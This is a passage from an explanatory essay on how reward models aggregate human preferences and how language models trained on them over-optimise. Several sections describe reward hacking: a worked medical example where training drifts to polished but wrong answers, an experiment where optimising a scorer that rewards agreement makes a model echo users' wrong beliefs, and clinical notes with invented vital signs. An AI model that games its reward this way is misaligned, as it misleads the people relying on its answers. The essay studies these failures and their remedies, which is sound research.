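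The paper favors a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward scores. It looks for a language model whose responses would win at least half of all comparisons, on average, against those of any other model that stays close enough to the original. No method can guarantee lower distortion. In the hospital's survey, it would choose A, which would be the worse choice if the majority were nearly indifferent between A and B. So a better guarantee in the worst case does not make the method better in every case. The paper's warning about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a single Bradley–Terry fit, also concerns the worst case. The top-ranked model could in theory be far less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, but this doesn't show that it is.

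### Overruling a unanimous preference

Another way to judge a method is to check whether it follows basic rules of fair voting. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, consider two:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the result should rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, the result should be that ranking.

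The fit to the hospital's survey already violates the second rule, because the majority ranking is A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C. The fit respects unanimous preferences when each option can have any score, as the Borda count always does. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can violate both rules when the scores must be weighted sums of fixed features.

In an invented example, everyone agrees that ten more years of life gained add 1 to a patient's utility, but people disagree about how to count past contributions to health insurance. Ten years of contributions add 1 for 60% of people and subtract 2 for the other 40%, who want to help those who could not afford to pay.

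| Patient | Years of contributions | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 20 | 19.9 |
| R | 10 | 20 |
| S | 0 | 10 |

Everyone prefers P to Q, and the majority ranks the patients in the order P, Q, R, S. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.29 for ten years of contributions and −0.07 for ten years of life. The model therefore ranks Q above P and counts longer life against a patient, although every respondent values it. No weighted sum can match the pooled answers exactly. A negative weight on years of life reduces the errors in the comparisons people disagree about, and those errors affect the likelihood more than the tiny difference between P and Q does.

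Reward models fit this description if developers keep a language model's internal features fixed and train only the final layer. A model that can also adjust its features has more freedom, so the theorem does not show that all reward models make this mistake. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for weighted sums that satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates them less often than the Bradley–Terry fit does, though running it efficiently with many options is still an open problem.

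### What averaging does to a minority

The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built for self-driving cars fits separate weights for each person and then averages them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often this gives a minority its way. They imagine two groups, each with identical members, and treat everyone's weights as an arrow of length one. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority's share of the disputed decisions is

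angle between the average and the majority's arrow / angle between the two groups' arrows

The table applies this formula to minorities of three sizes.

| Share of decisions the groups dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it loses most when the groups disagree most. But it would win nothing under a separate majority vote on each decision, so in this respect averaging is better for minorities than the paper's title suggests. The difference between averaging and voting may be small with real Moral Machine data, because averaging rarely changed the result of a vote between two options in the test by Noothigattu and colleagues.

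The minority does worse if people misreport their weights strategically. It can exaggerate its position to pull the average towards itself, but the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction and cancel the effect. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither side gains by changing its report. For a 30% minority, such an outcome exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86% of decisions. Misreporting strategically requires people to know roughly what others will report, which visitors to a website rarely do.

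Using the weights of one randomly chosen person would give each group its proportional share and remove the incentive to lie. But many people would object to leaving life-and-death policy to a lottery.

### Average effects and majorities

Political scientists have had a similar argument about the average marginal component effect, which the main Moral Machine analysis also uses. Their surveys typically ask people to choose between two invented candidates with randomly varied attributes. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average effect can point the opposite way from the majority's preference.

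Suppose a kidney survey describes patients by three yes-or-no attributes, one of which is high social status. 30% of respondents consider status first and favour patients with high status. The other 70% favour patients with low status, but only when the patients match on both other attributes. Giving a patient high status raises the first group's chance of choosing her over a random rival by 50 percentage points and lowers the second group's by 12.5. The average effect is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 12.5, or about 6 points in favour of high status, even though 70% of respondents prefer low status, other things being equal.

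Defenders of the average effect accept the mathematics but reply that it correctly measures how much an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what most election researchers want to know. For instance, nearly all voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one without handedness affecting any real election. An average effect close to zero would then be correct, and a count of how many people prefer right-handers would be misleading. They also show that the effect is a generalized Borda score, and agree that it does not measure how many people prefer an attribute or how likely a candidate is to win.

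Each side is right about a different question. A researcher who reports that "people prefer" to save high-status patients is claiming something about how many people hold that view, and the average effect does not support that claim. A minority with strong preferences might help explain why the Moral Machine's dilemmas and sliders gave different results for social status.

### The average as a compromise

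B is still a natural compromise for the hospital, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of respondents rank A last. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, found that people like such compromises when they decide for others. Participants saw how five people ranked three options, such as ways to divide work tasks, and picked one for the group. Few simply followed the majority. Most behaved as if they gave points for each rank, and over 60% gave more weight to avoiding low ranks than the Borda count does. Results from the general population were very similar in the United States and Sweden.

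The classic objection comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, who complained that the rule "relies on irrelevant factors". B beats A only because C is in the survey. If the hospital removed C, A would win by 60% to 40%, though nobody had changed their mind about A or B. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan compare how far the Borda count departs from majority rule with how far majority rule ignores the strength of preferences, and conclude that majority rule is better. That result depends on how they measure the two shortcomings, but Condorcet's objection is serious for reward models, where the options are whatever responses the developers happened to generate.

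Someone who defends fitted scores as a social compromise therefore has to justify the list of options, how often people compared them, and the weight given to each person's answers. People who answer more consistently can have more influence. Arguing that the scores maximize average utility also requires evidence of how strongly people feel, which comparisons alone do not provide.

Most importantly, she has to argue that compromise ought to settle the disagreement. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was very close to the true weight because the errors cancelled out. Prejudice against Roma people, which is common in parts of Europe, would not cancel out in an average of moral judgments, and a compromise between prejudice and equal treatment would still be unjust. A compromise on how much dependents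 should count is much easier to defend.

### Separate models for different people

Developers can avoid some of these compromises by training several reward models. In 2025, Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha and others proposed using a set of reward models in which the share favouring a response matches the share of annotators who favour it. For the hospital's survey, 60% of the models would rank A first and 40% would rank B first. This preserves the disagreement, although matching pairwise shares does not always show which opinions the same people hold. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies distortion to groups, so that poor results for one group are visible even when the average is good.

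Another approach is to group annotators by their answers and train a model for each group. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this with 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The models for their two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single shared model. They conclude that personalizing the models improved them, but the evidence is very weak because the gains were only about a percentage point and all three models did barely better than a coin toss.

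A single reward model could also serve different people if it responded to what they ask for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 tasks, each with four responses in different styles and prompts that each called for one of them. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a short, formal answer, while a request from someone running a workshop for teenagers called for a casual one. The best model chose correctly between two responses 70% of the time, but among all four only 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Language models wrote both the responses and the prompts, so the test shows how well reward models follow stated preferences, not whether they can work out what a real person wants.

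Personalization works best when each person can have what they want, as with the style of a chatbot's answers. A hospital with one kidney has to choose one patient, even when groups of people want it to go to different patients. It can fit a separate model to each group to find out what they disagree about, but it still needs a rule for choosing the patient.

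## Accurate reward models and the behaviour they produce

When developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, the language model's responses change, and eventually many of them may look unlike the responses used to measure the reward model's accuracy. A hospital that uses fitted weights applies them to whichever patients are waiting and doesn't produce new cases to get high scores.

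### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of answer to medical questions. Vague answers have a true value of 0, good answers 1, and polished but wrong answers −1. A reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the polished, wrong answers a 2. The language model hardly ever writes those, so when it writes two answers of different kinds to the same question, the reward model scores the better one higher 98.9% of the time.

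The table uses the formula from the section on pairwise comparisons. In that formula, a smaller λ means a weaker penalty for departing from the original language model.

| λ | Vague | Good | Polished but wrong | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.3% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
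| 0.25 | 9.6% | 58.5% | 31.9% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces vague answers with good ones. With a weak penalty, nearly every answer is polished and wrong, and the average score is the highest in the table. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the score from a fixed reward model almost always keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it improves for a time and then often declines. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduce the problem, but developers can't always afford them.

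A test on held-out answers could easily miss the mistake in the example. A random sample of 500 answers from the original model has a 61% chance of containing no polished, wrong answers, and one or two would hardly lower the measured accuracy. The section on measures of fit showed how easy questions hid errors on contested scenarios in the same way. Here, however, training can turn the rare cases into the usual ones.

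### When low error guarantees a good result

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound on the damage. They measure a trained model by its average true reward minus the penalty for departing from the original model. Its regret is how far it falls short of a model trained directly on the true reward. Then

regret ≤ 1/(2λ) × coverage factor × error

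The error is the variance, on the labelled data, of the difference between the true reward and the reward model's score. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between how often a trained model would give a response and how often that response appears in the labelled data, across models trained on the reward model, the true reward or any mixture of the two. The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum exactly and that the labelled data could include any response the original model might write.

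If the labelled data in the medical example come from the original model, the error is only 0.009. With λ at 1, the coverage factor is about 6 and the regret can't exceed 0.03, so the error is harmless. With λ at 0.1, the error is the same, but polished, wrong answers become almost 1,000 times as common as in the labelled data. The bound on regret rises to about 45, which is too high to be useful when true values run only from −1 to 1. The bound is an upper limit, and a large coverage factor does not make a disaster inevitable, but the actual regret in this case is about 2.4, which is ruinous.

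Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested how hard such mistakes are to correct. They had a language model answer trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and they instructed a scorer to reward agreement with the user. The language model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the scorer raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then labelled a sample of answers and replaced the scorer's verdict on each with the truth. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. When they changed the sampling so that about half the answers were overrated ones, 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

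In this experiment, the flaw was built into the scorer, and the effect of training was calculated exactly, without running it. The experiment therefore shows how optimisation exploits rare errors, but not how often real reward models contain them.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model on it. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing from 16 answers makes any response at most 16 times as common, which limits how much more common mistakes can become. In the medical example, this method returns a good answer 80% of the time and a polished, wrong one 1.6% of the time. The average true value is 0.79, well above anything in the table.

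Accuracy should therefore be a better guide to best-of-N sampling than to training, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. A reward model's average score on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

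The relationship was much weaker when 17 reward models were used to train a language model. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before this training, while a version trained on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model averaged 60.3. Reward models with poor benchmark scores tended to give poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the language model's average to about 60.3, provided that they suited the language model.

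Some of the highest-scoring reward models were a poor match for the language model being trained and often failed to improve it. They had started from a different language model, or had learned from comparisons on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the reward model itself.

These tests mostly measure skills with checkable answers. A reward model that reliably selects correct mathematics may still weigh honesty against kindness in a way its annotators would reject. A correlation of 0.87 on such tests is not evidence for or against that possibility.

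### Ranking everything correctly and teaching slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, because the algorithm makes responses with above-average scores more likely. If a language model's usual responses all get nearly the same score, the algorithm has little to reinforce.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward model's scores across the language model's own responses. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

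They also trained a small language model with several reward models, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. One reward model ranked every pair correctly because the researchers made it by squeezing the stand-in's own scores closer together. They rescaled all the reward models to a common range, so these differences are not just due to the unit of reward. The table shows four of the reward models.

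| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half of each kind | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| The standard dataset | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| None (perfect ranking, squeezed scores) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because there were only a few reward models and one was perfectly accurate by design. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

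Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Reward models that were accurate on the standard dataset but inaccurate on the language model's own responses trained it poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. A developer who saw only the last column of the table would consider the second and third models equally good.

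### The same data and different mistakes

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons, match each other on held-out data and still rank responses differently elsewhere. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. An explicit reward model has a final layer that outputs a score. An implicit one, as in direct preference optimization, calculates the score from how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the original. In each experiment, both designs started from the same language model and used the same data and Bradley–Terry likelihood. The table gives average accuracy across six language models.

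| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Held-out examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| Chat | Held-out examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

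After training on mathematics, explicit and implicit reward models were indistinguishable on held-out examples, but on another mathematics dataset the explicit model was almost perfect while the implicit one did no better than chance. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each model relies on exact wording. An explicit model's score depends on the language model's internal summary of the whole response, which captures much of its meaning. An implicit model's score depends more on the particular words, so learning to favour one response can lower the score of another that means the same thing.

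In a simpler experiment, the preferred responses all expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. The explicit and implicit reward models were both 100% accurate on new statements as long as the responses kept their original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit models fell to about 2%, far below chance.

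Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a closed route visiting every point in a network once. Implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any, so learning to judge did not require learning to write. The explicit design is also not always better. After training on chat, the implicit models did better on mathematics and programming.

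Rewording a request can also change how a model ranks the responses. Zhou and Li rephrased each request in their benchmark of stylistic preferences, described in the previous section, twice without changing what it asked for. The best conventional reward model was about as accurate on pairs as a much larger language model prompted to rank the responses. But the conventional reward model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the language model. Zhou and Li did not train anything with these scores, so their results don't show how much the inconsistency would affect a trained system.

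### Values from the underlying language model

Comparisons leave many scores undetermined, as the section on pairwise comparisons explained, so those scores must depend on something else. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that they depend partly on the language model from which developers build the reward model.

The researchers examined ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to classify language. These include agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

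The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so the models did not favour the same words regardless of the question.

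Benchmark accuracy barely reflects this difference. On RewardBench 2, three of the Gemma-based models score between 75% and 77%, and one of the Llama-based models scores 74%.

The ten models differ in size and training data, which might have explained the result. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. In further experiments, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, a gap remained between reward models based on Llama and those based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. The researchers also found that, before any preference training, Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in how likely they were to give the words as answers.

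This is direct evidence against reading a reward model's scores as its annotators' values. The annotators' choices were the same for both reward models, so those choices can't explain why one favours agency more than the other. The evidence about behaviour is weaker, because one-word answers are a narrow test and the researchers did not train language models with these reward models to see whether the difference carries over to ordinary conversations.

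### Fresh comparisons and earlier stopping

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons of the trained model's responses, retrain the reward model on them and train the language model again. This improves coverage by moving the labelled data towards the responses that training produces.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators and compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers used these comparisons to fit much smaller reward models, and then trained a 410-million-parameter language model.

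Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the latest ones. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four with every method. Restarting from the original language model in each round was reliable but limited how much the model could improve. Models that continued from earlier training often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round.

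With real annotators, fresh comparisons would reinforce any mistake that the annotators miss in every round, such as the polished, wrong medical answers.

Choosing carefully which responses to label can save much of this work. In another experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a language model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The scorer, a second language model instructed to reward completeness, overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Before training, the researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the scorer's instructions. In one version, these notes came from the original model. In the other, they came mainly from what the model would write after training with the unrevised scorer, with extra weight on rarer notes.

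| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, eight notes from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, eight targeted notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both versions of training made the notes more complete according to the original scorer. Only the labels on targeted notes prevented the inventions. A third language model rated quality because physicians could not review thousands of notes, so the result still needs checking against physicians' judgments.

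Developers can also limit how far training goes, either with a stronger penalty or by stopping early. In the invented medical example, the best λ is about 0.35, where the average true value reaches 0.49. But the reward model's average score keeps rising smoothly past that point, and its accuracy on the original answers stays at 98.9%. To find where to stop, developers need relevant experts to judge the trained model's own answers at several stages of training.
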